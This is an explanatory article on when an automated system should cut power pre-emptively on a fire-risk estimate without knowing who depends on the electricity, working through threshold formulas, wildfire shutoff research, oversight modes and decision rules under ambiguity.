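# When an AI system may cut power on a risk estimate without knowing who is affected

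## What is being decided, and what does the system not know?

A pre-emptive power cut disconnects a building, a circuit or an area because of an estimated risk of harm, before any fault or fire appears. Electric utilities in California and elsewhere cut power to whole districts when forecasts show a high risk that their lines will start a wildfire, a practice they call a public safety power shutoff. A cut can hurt the people it is meant to protect, because some of them rely on electrically powered machines to stay alive. An automated system that monitors for danger may have a fair estimate of the fire risk but no information about who needs the power.

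In an invented example, a monitoring system estimates a 10% chance of an electrical fire in a building within the next hour. The fire is the hazard, the event that a cut should prevent. The system can cut the power or hold, which means leaving it on. A cut would remove 90% of the risk, leaving a 1% chance of fire because wiring that has already overheated may still ignite.

To compare a burnt building with a stopped medical device, the example uses equivalent fatalities, a unit into which analysts convert deaths, injuries and other losses. A fire counts as 0.05 equivalent fatalities for property damage, plus 0.005 for each person present, equivalent to a 1 in 200 chance of death for each of them. A power cut counts as 0.001 for spoiled food and interrupted work, regardless of who is there, plus 0.02 for each dependent person. A dependent person is someone whom a loss of power could seriously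 harm, such as a person with no backup for their oxygen concentrator (a machine that draws oxygen from room air).

The system does not know how many people are in the building or how many of them depend on its power. The building may be empty, or it may hold 100 people, of whom either 1 or 5 are dependent.

Any rule for when to cut power implies some rate of exchange between property and lives. Stating that rate lets people dispute it, though some readers will find it crude to measure both on one scale.

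### The four outcomes

The system cuts or holds, and the fire comes or does not. Losses are in equivalent fatalities.

| Choice and event | Chance, given the choice | Empty | 100 people, 1 dependent | 100 people, 5 dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, no fire | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold, fire | 10% | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cut, no fire | 99% | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.101 |
| Cut, fire anyway | 1% | 0.051 | 0.571 | 0.651 |

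*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes errors of omission, where a system fails to act when it should, from errors of commission, where it acts inappropriately. Leaving the power on before a fire is an error of omission, while cutting it when no fire was coming is an error of commission, usually called a false positive.

The line for "cut, no fire" includes both cases where the cut prevented a fire and cases where there would have been no fire anyway. Suppose the system faces this situation a hundred times and cuts power every time. In about 90 cases there would have been no fire anyway, in 9 the cut prevents one, and in 1 the building burns regardless. Nobody in the building afterwards can tell the 9 from the 90. People can see a fire that follows a decision to hold, but not one that a cut prevented, so a count of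 visible results will make a sound policy of cutting look worse than it is.

In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners tell infrastructure owners to learn how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. In the example, there are nine false positives for every true one. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on how much harm each false positive does, which ranges from 0.001 to 0.101 depending on who is inside.

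### Acting on a forecast and reacting to a fault

A pre-emptive power cut is based on weak evidence, but there is more time to weigh it than when a circuit breaker opens on a short circuit. The breaker reacts to direct evidence of something that has already happened, and there is very little time to act.

Better sensors are moving utilities from detecting faults toward predicting them. T&D World (2025), a power industry trade magazine, describes a Southern California Edison system called AWARE, which looks for subtle distortions in the electrical waveform that may point to equipment under stress before it fails. Earlier tools allowed a faster response, which could limit the damage, but they did not predict the fault. Stress warnings come earlier, but some of the equipment that triggers them would never have failed.

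How much time a forecast gives operators to decide depends on the deadline. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include staff of the French and Dutch grid operators, distinguishes preventive actions, which operators plan when they can foresee a problem, from remedial actions, which they take in real time. Each has a "Last Time To Decide", the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. After an overload alarm, for instance, operators must act before the heated line expands so far that it disconnects automatically.

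The building in the example has no such clear deadline. Throwing the switch takes moments, but the fire could start in any minute of the hour. If the risk is spread evenly, a six-minute delay carries about a one-percentage-point chance of fire. That is a reason not to delay for a telephone call, but not enough to rule one out.

### The fire and the people inside

The 10% is a forecast of a future event, so it should be tested for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When the system gives a 10% risk, a fire should follow about one time in ten. Cutting the power undermines this test because it prevents most of the fires that would have confirmed the forecasts. The system's owners would have to check the forecasts on occasions when the power stayed on, or send electricians to look for the defect after a cut.

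Who is in the building is already settled when the system has to decide. A caretaker may know, and a door counter or a register of medical equipment might reveal part of the answer. What the system knows therefore depends partly on which sources its designers connected it to. Whether asking is worth the delay depends on the value of information, which is how much learning a fact before deciding would improve the expected outcome. A fact that would not change the decision has no value in this sense.

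A higher chance of fire always favours cutting the power, but more people inside can favour either choice. A hundred occupants raise the loss from a fire from 0.05 to 0.55, while any dependent people among them raise the loss from a cut. In the empty building, the loss from a cut is one fiftieth of the loss from a fire. The ratio is about one twenty-sixth with 1 dependent person among the hundred, and a little under a fifth with 5. Cutting has a lower expected loss than holding when the probability of the hazard is above a threshold. This threshold probability rises with the ratio, so the same 10% chance of fire can justify a cut in one of these buildings but not in another.

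The system has a probability for the fire but none for the three possible occupancies. The 10% is also uncertain. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that designers typically build AI systems for uncertainty that statistics can represent, and that infrastructure crises often involve other kinds. A forecast that was well calibrated in ordinary offices may be unreliable in a building that someone turned into an emergency shelter last night. The same change would put more dependent people inside, so the system's estimates of the fire risk and of who would be affected can become less reliable at the same time.

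### Where "off" is not a safe state

Many machines, such as saws, presses and electric heaters, can do no harm when they are off, because the danger comes from the energy in them. The same reasoning does not necessarily make cutting power to a whole building the cautious choice whenever there is doubt.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. Borrowing the name from the philosophers' puzzle about a runaway tram, they describe an "AI trolley problem" in which a system must either continue service under unsafe conditions or interrupt it to prevent something worse. Their guiding principle is that a temporary loss of power is better than a wildfire, a severe injury or a death, and they want designers to build that priority into AI systems. Besides the wildfire shutoffs,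 they cite a case in Utah where a woman climbed onto a live transformer and operators disabled the equipment, which cut power to more than 800 homes.

The Utah decision was surely right. The danger to the woman was obvious and immediate, and for most households a local outage is a nuisance. As a general rule, however, the principle assumes that severe injury and death lie only on the side of leaving the power on. For some equipment they lie on the other side too:

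- A ventilator breathes for a patient who cannot. Once its battery runs down, the loss of power is the emergency.
- A lift normally has brakes that hold the car when the current fails, so "off" is safe as far as falling goes. It still leaves passengers stuck between floors, and in the example there remains a 1% chance that the building around them will catch fire.
- A water pump at rest cannot injure the person repairing it. The upper floors of a tall building may lose their water, though, and a basement that relies on pumping may flood. If the pump feeds sprinklers and has no separate supply, the cut also removes a defence against the fire it should prevent.

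In all of these cases, the electricity is preventing some harm, so it is useful to ask what happens when the machine stops, and how soon. A building can contain some machines that are safe to stop and others that aren't, and a cut at the main switch stops the heater and the ventilator alike. Cutting only the suspect circuit would often be better, if the system knows which circuit that is and what it powers.

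Standards for automated systems leave this problem to the designer. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point to ISO 21448, an international standard that stresses defining the conditions a system can handle, detecting when it has left them and then triggering a safe fallback. That fallback need not be to switch off. Stewart and colleagues recommend that an AI system that is unsure of its output hand control to a person or to a conservative set of rules. This is a safe state for the controller, and it leaves the building's power on until the person or the rules decide otherwise.

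### Three grades of authority

A system can estimate risk without having the power to act on it. It may only recommend a cut, which a person must then approve; this approval is called confirmation. It may act unless vetoed, announcing the cut and giving someone a set time to stop it. Or it may act and report, cutting power at once and telling people afterwards.

Choosing between these grades partly means choosing which error to risk when nobody answers. Suppose the warning comes at three in the morning and the duty manager is asleep. If the system only recommends, the power stays on and the building faces the full 10% risk. If it acts unless vetoed, the power goes off and any oxygen concentrator without a battery stops.

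Sharma and Pursiainen use a largely matching set of four modes of oversight. With a human in the loop, human approval is part of the decision. With a human on the loop, the system runs autonomously, but a supervisor can interrupt or override it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without routine intervention, within limits its designers have set. In the fourth mode, human in command, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation rules. This mode can apply on top of any of the other three, since somebody must choose the threshold even for a system that needs no approval to act.

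A supervisor who overrides a power cut can restore electricity but cannot undo an injury that happened during the outage. A veto therefore protects someone who depends on electricity only if it comes before the cut or very soon after.

Sharma and Pursiainen would reserve full automation for tasks such as balancing load within milliseconds, where people are too slow, and require approval for high-consequence decisions. The building falls between these cases because the stakes are high and an hour is long enough to ask someone but perhaps not long enough to get an answer. The EU AI Act does not settle the choice either. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it treats AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee them, but does not prohibit fully automated operation.

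### What AI does in grids and buildings today

In 2025 and 2026, most AI in grid operations forecasts or advises. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes using machine learning to improve forecasts and give operators real-time recommendations. Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, slides from a US national laboratory, likewise describes AI that assists operators and takes over repetitive tasks. Even advisory tools are less common than these plans suggest. Mussi and colleagues found that grid engineers still explore solutions by hand in simulations, with limited access to automated assistants.

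There are exceptions. Stewart and colleagues write that the utility Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to predict transformer failures, and that the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. This software does act on the grid, but its purpose is to keep customers supplied, so it is weak evidence about systems that would disconnect them.

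A microgrid, which is closer to the scale of a building, is a local group of generators and consumers that can separate from the main grid and run by itself. In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI in microgrids up to July 2022 and found mostly simulations and experiments, in which the software either made suggestions to people or triggered decisions automatically. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a growing number of later, more ambitious proposals to use AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions, in power systems and other critical fields. They find that human oversight is inadequate and that safety guarantees are missing when conditions change. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions"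 for such equipment.

Stewart and colleagues suggest that utilities move from AI advice to AI action in stages. A utility first runs the AI alongside its operators without letting it act, then has people approve its recommendations, and automates specific functions once a pilot has met a clear standard, such as 99% of recommendations proving correct. That standard suits a tool for locating faults, because a crew can dig and see whether the fault is there. It doesn't suit pre-emptive power cuts, because even if a system is perfectly calibrated, nine out of ten cuts it makes at a 10% fire risk will happen when no fire was coming. Its owners therefore need a measure of success that accounts for the harm its errors cause.

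## How high must the risk be before a cut is worth making?

When the system knows who is in the building, it can calculate the threshold probability from the loss a fire would cause, the share of the risk a cut would remove, and the harm the cut would do.

### The threshold when occupancy is known

Let p be the probability of the hazard and L the loss if it happens. Holding then has an expected loss of p × L. A cut removes a share e of the risk, but it also has a cost C, which people bear whether or not a fire was coming. The expected loss from cutting is therefore C plus what remains of the fire risk, (1 − e) × p × L. Comparing the two, cutting is better when

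p × e × L > C

The left-hand side is the loss that a cut prevents on average. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the threshold probability, p*:

p* = C / (e × L)

In the invented example, e is 0.9. For the empty building, C is 0.001 equivalent fatalities and L is 0.05, so the threshold p* is 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.05), or about 2.2%. For the full building, L is 0.55. With one dependent person, C is 0.021 and the threshold is about 4.2%. With five, C is 0.101 and the threshold is about 20.4%.

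| | Empty | 100 people, 1 dependent | 100 people, 5 dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold probability | 2.2% | 4.2% | 20.4% |
| Expected loss from holding at 10% risk | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Expected loss from cutting at 10% risk | 0.0015 | 0.0265 | 0.1065 |
| Better choice | Cut | Cut | Hold |

If none of the hundred depended on the power, the threshold would be only 0.2%, because the cut would protect a hundred people and cause only some spoiled food and interrupted work. Each dependent person adds about four percentage points. At a 10% risk, cutting is right if two people in the building depend on the power (threshold 8.3%) but wrong if three do (12.3%). Without the number of dependent people, a system cannot determine whether to cut the power at that risk.

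An alert that reads "medium risk" is therefore not enough to decide whether to cut power until somebody has stated the losses from cutting and from not cutting. Most people would call 10% a medium risk, yet it is more than four times the threshold for the empty building and about half the threshold with five dependent people. Official fire maps have the same limitation because, as Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald (2020) point out in *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs*, the maps US agencies publish rank areas on relative scales, such as 1 to 5 or low to high. Those grades are enough for deciding where to station fire crews, but to apply the formula, somebody still has to assign a probability and a loss to each one.

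The share of risk removed, e, also depends on how people define the hazard. *Wildfire Risk Metric Impact on Public Safety Power Shutoff Cost Savings* (Greenough, Murakami and colleagues, 2024) reports that transmission line failures account for less than 10% of reported wildfire ignitions in California, although power lines caused nine of the state's twenty most destructive fires. Switching off a line removes nearly all of the risk if p is the chance that the line starts a fire, but much less if p is the chance of any wildfire in the district, because campfires and arson can still start one. An analyst who combined the district's p with the line's e would greatly overstate the benefit of a cut.

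### The same rule in weather forecasting

Meteorologists call this rule the cost-loss model. Someone can pay C to protect against weather that would otherwise cause a loss L, as when a fruit grower lights heaters on a night when frost may kill the blossom. If the heaters work perfectly, e is 1 and the grower should light them whenever the chance of frost exceeds C / L. If the heaters cost $1,000 a night and the crop is worth $20,000, the threshold is 5%. A neighbour with the same heaters and a less valuable crop has a higher threshold, and can be right to leave them off given the same forecast. This is one reason for forecasters to publish probabilities and leave the decision to the people who know their own costs.

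The same grower pays for the heaters and loses the crop if they stay unlit. But a power cut may stop one person's oxygen concentrator and save another person's property. The formula adds up both kinds of loss regardless of who bears them.

Lesage-Landry, Pellerin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Scheduling Public Safety Power Shutoffs*, derive a rule of the same form for a utility that decides each day whether to cut power the next day. The utility cuts when the expected risk, given today's weather, is at least the cost of a shutoff divided by the cost of a fire. They add two refinements that a one-off decision does not need:

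- Switching has a price. If the power is on, the cost of sending crews to disconnect it raises the threshold. If the power is already off, one more day without it postpones the cost of inspecting and re-energising the lines, which lowers the threshold. It can therefore make sense to extend a shutoff at a risk that would not have justified starting one.
- A utility may have planned for only a certain number of shutoffs in a season and face a penalty for each extra one. A shutoff today then leaves fewer for worse days, so the expected future cost of having one fewer counts as part of C.

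In the version with a fixed budget and a penalty, the daily cost of a shutoff includes only the utility's lost revenue and the cost of its crews. The penalty for exceeding the budget accounts for the harm to customers. In the hypothetical building, leaving that harm out of the daily comparison would keep the threshold at 0.2%, no matter how many of the hundred people depended on the power.

### How wrong the estimate can be

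The thresholds show how far off p can be before the right decision changes. In the empty building, the 10% estimate could be four times the true risk and cutting would still be right. With one dependent person, it could be twice the true risk. With five, holding is right unless the true risk is more than double the estimate.

An estimate can be vague without being biased. If the system thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, the expected losses are the same as for a firm 10%. People may not treat the two alike. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), a paper on displaying uncertain forecasts, describes earlier experiments with mock shutoff decisions in which participants chose more cautiously when a chart showed a 95% interval than when it showed a 50% interval. They may have been checking whether the interval crossed the threshold. A wide interval around 10% would cross the 4.2%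 threshold for the building with one dependent person, but that alone is no reason to change the decision.

A biased estimate is more dangerous, and the bias is hard to detect when events are rare. Suppose the monitoring system has forecast a 10% chance of fire on 20 occasions when the power stayed on, and no fire followed. This would happen about 12% of the time even with a perfectly calibrated system, so the owners could not conclude that the system overestimates the risk.

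Wildfires are far rarer. Greenough and colleagues (2024) used records of past fires to convert two daily forecasts from the US Geological Survey into ignition probabilities. One forecast is a 0-to-150 index of how flammable the vegetation is, and the other estimates the chance of a fire that burns more than 500 acres. On days in the top band of the flammability index, the observed chance of a large fire was between 1.1 and 7 in a million per square kilometre, depending on the year. In the top band of the large-fire forecast, it was between 3.8 and 18.2 in a million. At 5 in a million, an analyst would need 10,000 square kilometres and 200 days in the top band to see about ten fires, which is still a small number for estimating a probability.

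They then compared both forecasts with the large fires of 2001 to 2020 at 12 points on a test grid in the American Southwest. The large-fire forecast's total error was 12% lower than the flammability index's, though it did worse at 4 of the 12 points. In three of the plans that Greenough and colleagues compared, using the flammability index left the riskiest line on, while no plan based on the large-fire forecast did so. Both forecasts cover fires from all causes, and the researchers warn that public indices may be poor at predicting fires started by power equipment.

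Inspections after a shutoff can supply some of the missing evidence. Rhodes and colleagues report that after the first major shutoff in northern California, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric confirmed at least 100 cases of wind damage along the 25,000 miles of line it had switched off. They write that any of these could have sparked a fire. Many fallen lines start no fire, so the damage doesn't prove that fires would have followed, but it does show that the forecast of dangerous wind had some basis.

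Good past performance may also fail to carry over to new conditions. Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty*, note that climate change may shift the probabilities of ignition, which makes them harder to estimate from records. They therefore plan for the worst set of probabilities within a chosen distance of the forecast. On a 24-bus test grid (a bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect), this lowered average monthly costs by 1% compared with trusting the forecast. The method needs care where a cut can injure people, because planning for the highest plausible p always favours cutting. An equally cautious estimate of C would favour keeping the power on, since more people may depend on it than anyone expects.

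### Many buildings, few fires

A 10% forecast is harder to justify than it sounds. In another invented example, a company monitors 10,000 buildings for a year, 10 of which would have an electrical fire. Its system raises an alarm before 9 of the 10 fires. It also raises a false alarm in each building once every ten years on average, a rate that any single owner would probably find excellent.

If each of 10,000 buildings has one false alarm per decade, there are 1,000 false alarms a year. Adding the 9 true alarms makes 1,009, so the chance of fire after an alarm is about 0.9%, which is below the threshold even for the empty building. For that chance to reach 10%, there could be only 81 false alarms a year, or about one per building every 123 years.

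Take the same figures and suppose that every building holds 100 people, one of them dependent. The cuts would prevent 90% of the 9 fires that the system predicts, and so about 4.5 equivalent fatalities a year. With 81 false alarms, there are 90 cuts, which cause about 1.9 equivalent fatalities, so the policy does more good than harm. With 1,000 false alarms, the cuts cause about 21, nearly five times as many as they prevent.

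A developer can know that the system catches nine fires in ten and rarely raises a false alarm in any one building, and still be wrong to let it cut power. To work out how likely a fire is when the alarm goes off, the developer also needs the base rate, which is how often fires happen. The base rate varies between places, so the same alarm may mean a 10% chance of fire in old buildings with bad wiring but 1% in new ones, even if the sensors work equally well in both.

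### Choosing across a network

Utilities usually choose among hundreds of lines rather than deciding about a single building. Switching off a line may black out a town or affect no one, depending on whether power can reach the same customers by another route. A threshold for each line's fire risk doesn't account for how many customers would lose power.

Rhodes and colleagues built what they describe as the first optimisation model to weigh both sides when a utility plans a shutoff a few days or less ahead. For each possible combination of lines, generators and customers left on, the model adds up the power delivered, D, and the fire risk of everything still energised, R. It then looks for the combination that maximises

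(1 − α) × D − α × R

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only delivered power counts, and at 1 only fire risk does, so the best plan is to turn everything off. For one line considered alone, the formula again reduces to a threshold, and the line should be switched off if α times its risk exceeds (1 − α) times the power that customers would lose. The weight thus sets how much lost power is worth accepting for a given reduction in fire risk. Rhodes and colleagues do not choose a value for α because reliable figures for the costs of fires and outages are hard to obtain. They solve the problem for α in steps of 0.01 and let the operator choose among the resulting plans.

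The researchers used a test grid with 73 buses, laid out over southern California, Nevada and western Arizona on a fire-risk map they drew themselves. They compared the optimised plans with two simpler rules. The area rule shuts off a whole region when its total risk passes a limit, and the line rule shuts off each line whose own risk passes a limit. Under both rules, the grid then delivers as much power as it can with the equipment still on. Risk is measured in the map's relative units.

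| Plan | Remaining fire risk | Power served (MW) | Power lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 746.2 | 8,550 | 0 |
| Optimised, medium risk | 319.5 | 8,540 | 10 |
| Line rule, medium risk | 332.8 | 8,220 | 330 |
| Optimised, low risk | 58.4 | 7,210 | 1,340 |
| Line rule, low risk | 70.8 | 6,260 | 2,290 |
| Area rule | 186.1 | 5,700 | 2,850 |

Among the three low-risk plans, the area rule did worst on both measures. The optimised plan lost about 41% less power than the line rule (the paper's text gives 25%, which does not match its table). At medium risk, the optimised plan removed over half of the fire risk while losing 10 megawatts. It kept some high-risk lines on because they carried a lot of power, and switched off safer lines that carried little.

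Part of that saving comes from giving up redundancy. The optimised grid has a tree-like shape with no spare routes, so it no longer meets the usual requirement that a grid keep working when any single component fails. One more fault could black out customers who are counted as served under the plan. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this but think losing redundancy is better than a deliberate blackout.

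A second limitation matters more for people who depend on powered medical equipment. The formula lets a planner give extra weight to a hospital or another essential service, but the test gave every customer the same weight per megawatt. A home oxygen concentrator draws a few hundred watts at most, so a plan that counts only megawatts gives its user less weight than a shop's air conditioning.

### When the cut itself changes the risk

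Rhodes and colleagues give each energised line a fixed risk, but cutting one line sends its electricity along others, and heavily loaded lines are more likely to fail. *Enhancing Operational Grid Resilience Against Wildfires Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainties* (Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) describes how a shutoff lowers the ignition risk on lines that lose current and raises it on lines that gain it. The harm from an outage also shifts, because people leave the darkened district for shelters elsewhere, where a power failure then becomes more serious. A planner who treats p, L and C as fixed may therefore choose a cut that looks right on each line separately but moves the danger to a place where more people need the power.

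In their 2025 model, Greenough and colleagues give each line one probability of starting a fire when it is on and another when it is off. They also weight the damage from a fire by the social vulnerability of the districts the line crosses. This weighting protects poorer communities from fire but makes a shutoff of the lines near them more likely. If those lines also supply the same communities, the people it is meant to protect may also suffer more from the outage.

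A power line may be almost equally safe at any load up to some point and much more dangerous beyond it. Such jumps are hard to handle with conventional optimisation, so Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Their program trained on a simulated grid for 10,000 days, choosing which switches to open or close during each day. They compared it with two layouts that stayed fixed all day. One was optimised without accounting for the effect of load on failures, and the other on the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with load.

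On a 54-bus grid, with the jump in risk at 40% to 60% of a line's capacity, the learned policy cost about $1,700 a day. The straight-line layout cost between $1,842 and $1,912, and the layout that ignored load cost more than $5,000. This is weak evidence that the learned policy is better than the straight-line layout, because the difference of $139 to $216 is smaller than the standard deviation of the learned policy's own results, which was over $500. The difference is also close to what the policy saved by making two fewer switching operations at $100 each. With the jump at 60%, the learned policy had slightly more line failures than the straight-line layout, 0.34 a day compared with 0.25.

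The difference was larger on a 138-bus grid in an extreme fire scenario, where the chance of failure jumped to as much as 90% once a line carried more than a tenth of its capacity.

| Policy on the 138-bus grid | Line failures per day | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.20 | $327,615 |
| Fixed layout, straight-line risk | 1.14 | $396,996 |
| Fixed layout, load ignored | 11.06 | $1,136,818 |

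The learned policy achieved this by deliberately cutting off four groups of customers, so that almost no current had to cross the fire area. In the simulation, these pre-emptive cuts prevented larger outages later. But the learned policy had trained on the same failure curve that Raut and colleagues used to test it, while the straight-line layout was based on a wrong one. The learned policy could also change the network during the day, unlike the two fixed layouts. Because of these advantages, the comparison doesn't show how much learning itself helped. The researchers also assumed the curve instead of measuring it, and a utility that trained such a program on a mistaken curve would get a policy poorly suited to its actual grid.

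The simulation includes the costs of energy, switching and undelivered power, but not the damage a fire does. A failed line adds to the cost only because customers lose supply. This means that L in the threshold formula leaves out burnt houses and deaths. The results therefore show how to keep more customers connected during a fire season, but cannot show what fire risk justifies disconnecting them.

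The price of an outage is just as much a choice. Raut and colleagues price each undelivered megawatt-hour at $10 on the smaller grid and $2,000 on the larger one. Greenough and colleagues (2024) price it at $5,000. All else equal, the threshold rises in proportion to C, so a shutoff that is justified at the lowest of these prices might need a fire risk hundreds of times higher to be justified at the highest.

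## What changes when nobody knows who is there?

A fire threatens everyone in a building, while a power cut mainly threatens the people who depend on electricity. A system that does not know who is inside is therefore unsure of both losses in the threshold formula.

### People on both sides of the sum

In the invented example, a cut at a 10% risk lowers the chance of fire by nine percentage points. Each person present therefore adds 0.00045 equivalent fatalities (9% of 0.005) to the benefit of cutting, while each dependent person adds 0.02 to its cost. If N people are in the building and d of them depend on its power, the net benefit of cutting is

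0.0035 + 0.00045 × N − 0.02 × d

The net benefit of 0.0035 applies to an empty building, where only property is at stake. About 44 people at risk from the fire balance one person at risk from the cut. With one person inside who depends on the power, cutting is better than holding only if at least 37 people are present. Someone using an oxygen concentrator would therefore lose power only when enough other people were in the building, which will trouble anyone who doubts that harms to different people can be added up.

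In a large building the headcount hardly matters, because it raises both losses in nearly the same proportion. If 1% of the occupants depend on the power, the threshold probability is 4.2% with 100 people inside and 4.4% with 10,000. If 5% do, the threshold is 20.4% with 100 and 22.2% with 10,000. At a 10% risk, cutting power to a very large building makes sense only if fewer than about 2.3% of the people there depend on it.

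That figure depends on how dangerous the fire is. If good alarms and wide stairs halved each occupant's chance of dying, it would take about 89 people to balance one dependent person, and holding would be right more often.

### What the answer is worth

Suppose the system's owners can at least estimate how likely each occupancy is. They give a 30% chance that the building is empty, a 50% chance that it holds 100 people with one dependent on the power, and a 20% chance that it holds 100 people with five dependent on the power.

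| | Empty | 100 people, 1 dependent | 100 people, 5 dependent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 50% | 20% | |
| Net benefit of always cutting | +0.0035 | +0.0285 | −0.0515 | +0.0050 |
| Net benefit of choosing with full knowledge | +0.0035 | +0.0285 | 0 | +0.0153 |

Cutting power without knowing who is there avoids 0.0050 equivalent fatalities on average, compared with leaving it on. A system that learned the occupancy before deciding would avoid 0.0153, because it would leave the power on when five people depended on it. The difference, 0.0103, is the value of information, and it is about twice the gain from cutting without knowing. These figures leave out the time that checking takes.

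All of this value comes from recognising the building with five dependent people. Distinguishing an empty building from one with a single dependent person adds nothing, since the system should cut power in both. Even a perfect people counter would not help. If it showed 100 people inside, the chance that five were dependent would rise from 20% to about 29%, and cutting would still be slightly better on average. The owners would do better to spend their money on finding out who depends on the power.

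Cutting power without knowing who is there is the better choice by only a narrow margin. Holding off would be better if the chance of five dependent people were above about 27%, with the other two possibilities keeping their 3-to-5 ratio. It would also be better if the fire risk were below 8.6%, which is not far under the estimated 10%. For a building known to be empty, that threshold is 2.2%.

### Choosing without the probabilities

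The owners may have no basis for the probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, meaning that people can list the possibilities but not say how likely each one is.

One old rule is to treat every possibility as equally likely. The average net benefit of cutting is then −0.0065, so the system should leave the power on. Adding a fourth possibility, in which 100 people are present and none is dependent, raises the average to +0.0073, so the system should cut. The decision therefore depends on how somebody happens to divide up the cases.

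The statistician Leonard Savage proposed another rule, now known as minimax regret, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret is how much worse the result of a choice is than the best result possible in the situation that turns out to be real. The rule is to take the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Regret | Empty | 100 people, 1 dependent | 100 people, 5 dependent | Worst |
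|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 0 | 0 | 0.0515 | 0.0515 |
| Hold | 0.0035 | 0.0285 | 0 | 0.0285 |

Minimax regret therefore favours leaving the power on, while expected value with the owners' probabilities favours cutting it. Minimax regret is attractive because it needs no invented probabilities and limits how badly wrong the decision can be. It also counts the harm from a needless cut and from a missed one on the same scale.

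The rule ignores likelihood altogether, which is its weakness. A case with five dependent people would count the same whether its probability was one in a thousand or one in two. The result again depends heavily on which cases are listed. If the worst case were three dependent people instead of five, the largest regret from cutting would be 0.0115 and the rule would favour a cut. With four, it would be 0.0315 and the rule would favour holding. The owners still have to judge which cases to take seriously, but they record that judgement as a list instead of as probabilities that others could check.

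The main argument for expected value is consistency. Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had probabilities in mind. In the example, someone who holds off on cutting the power accepts more expected harm than necessary if they think the chance that five people depend on it is below about 27%.

Daniel Ellsberg challenged those conditions in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) with an urn of 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Defenders of expected value regard this as a mistake, but others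 think it reasonable to prefer known odds.

A compromise is to use a range of probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) sets out a rule for doing this, which is to work out the expected result of each choice under every probability in the range and pick the choice whose worst expected result is best. Suppose the chance of five dependent people is somewhere between 10% and 40%. Both expected losses are highest at 40%, where they are 0.053 from cutting and 0.044 from holding, so this rule favours holding. Minimax regret favours cutting over the same range, because holding when cutting is better could add up to 0.012 to the expected loss, while cutting when holding is better could add at most 0.009. When the range includes the 27% break-even point, cautious rules can favour different choices, and finding out more is likely to help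 more than choosing a cleverer rule.

A planner who considers only the worst case may see no reason to find out more. In their 2025 shutoff model, Greenough and colleagues use a setting that runs from trusting the forecast probabilities to planning for the worst outcome. They calculate the value of knowing in advance which lines will fail. This value is between $9,360 and $24,800 a day for a planner who trusts the forecast, depending on how many of the three riskiest lines may stay on, and falls to zero near the worst-case end of the setting.

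The same thing happens in the invented example. The worst expected loss from holding is 0.055, in a full building. With full knowledge the system would still hold when five people were dependent, so its worst expected loss would still be 0.055. By that measure there is no point in phoning the caretaker, even if the call is free. This is a good reason not to use worst-case planning to decide what information to collect.

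### Medical registers and the people missing from them

The most direct evidence of dependence is a list of people who have said they need the power. California's utilities keep one through Medical Baseline, a programme that offers cheaper energy and extra shutoff warnings to customers with certain medical conditions or equipment. The California Public Utilities Commission's draft *Resolution E-5169* (2021) puts enrolment at 464,737 out of about 17 million customers, or 2.7%. Nobody knew how many customers were eligible, but Pacific Gas and Electric had found that two-thirds of those who were did not know about the programme. According to the draft, people who qualify but have not enrolled may miss shutoff notices.

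The utilities also enrolled some people who were not eligible. They stopped checking eligibility during the pandemic and could not say how many of the new enrolments were genuine.

PG&E's *2026 Access and Functional Needs (AFN) Plan for Public Safety Power Shutoff* (2026) has figures as of December 2025 that give rough enrolment rates among residential customers of the three large electric utilities. These rates are not comparable with the 2.7%, which also covers a gas company with few enrolled customers.

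| Utility | Enrolled, whole service area | Enrolled, high-fire-risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Southern California Edison | 2.4% | 3.2% |

All three utilities have enrolment rates about a third higher in the areas where shutoffs are most likely. A system that used the average for the whole service area would therefore underestimate the number of enrolled people it was about to disconnect. Edison's rate may be lower than the other two because fewer of its customers need the programme or because fewer have heard of it, and it is impossible to tell which from the enrolment figures alone.

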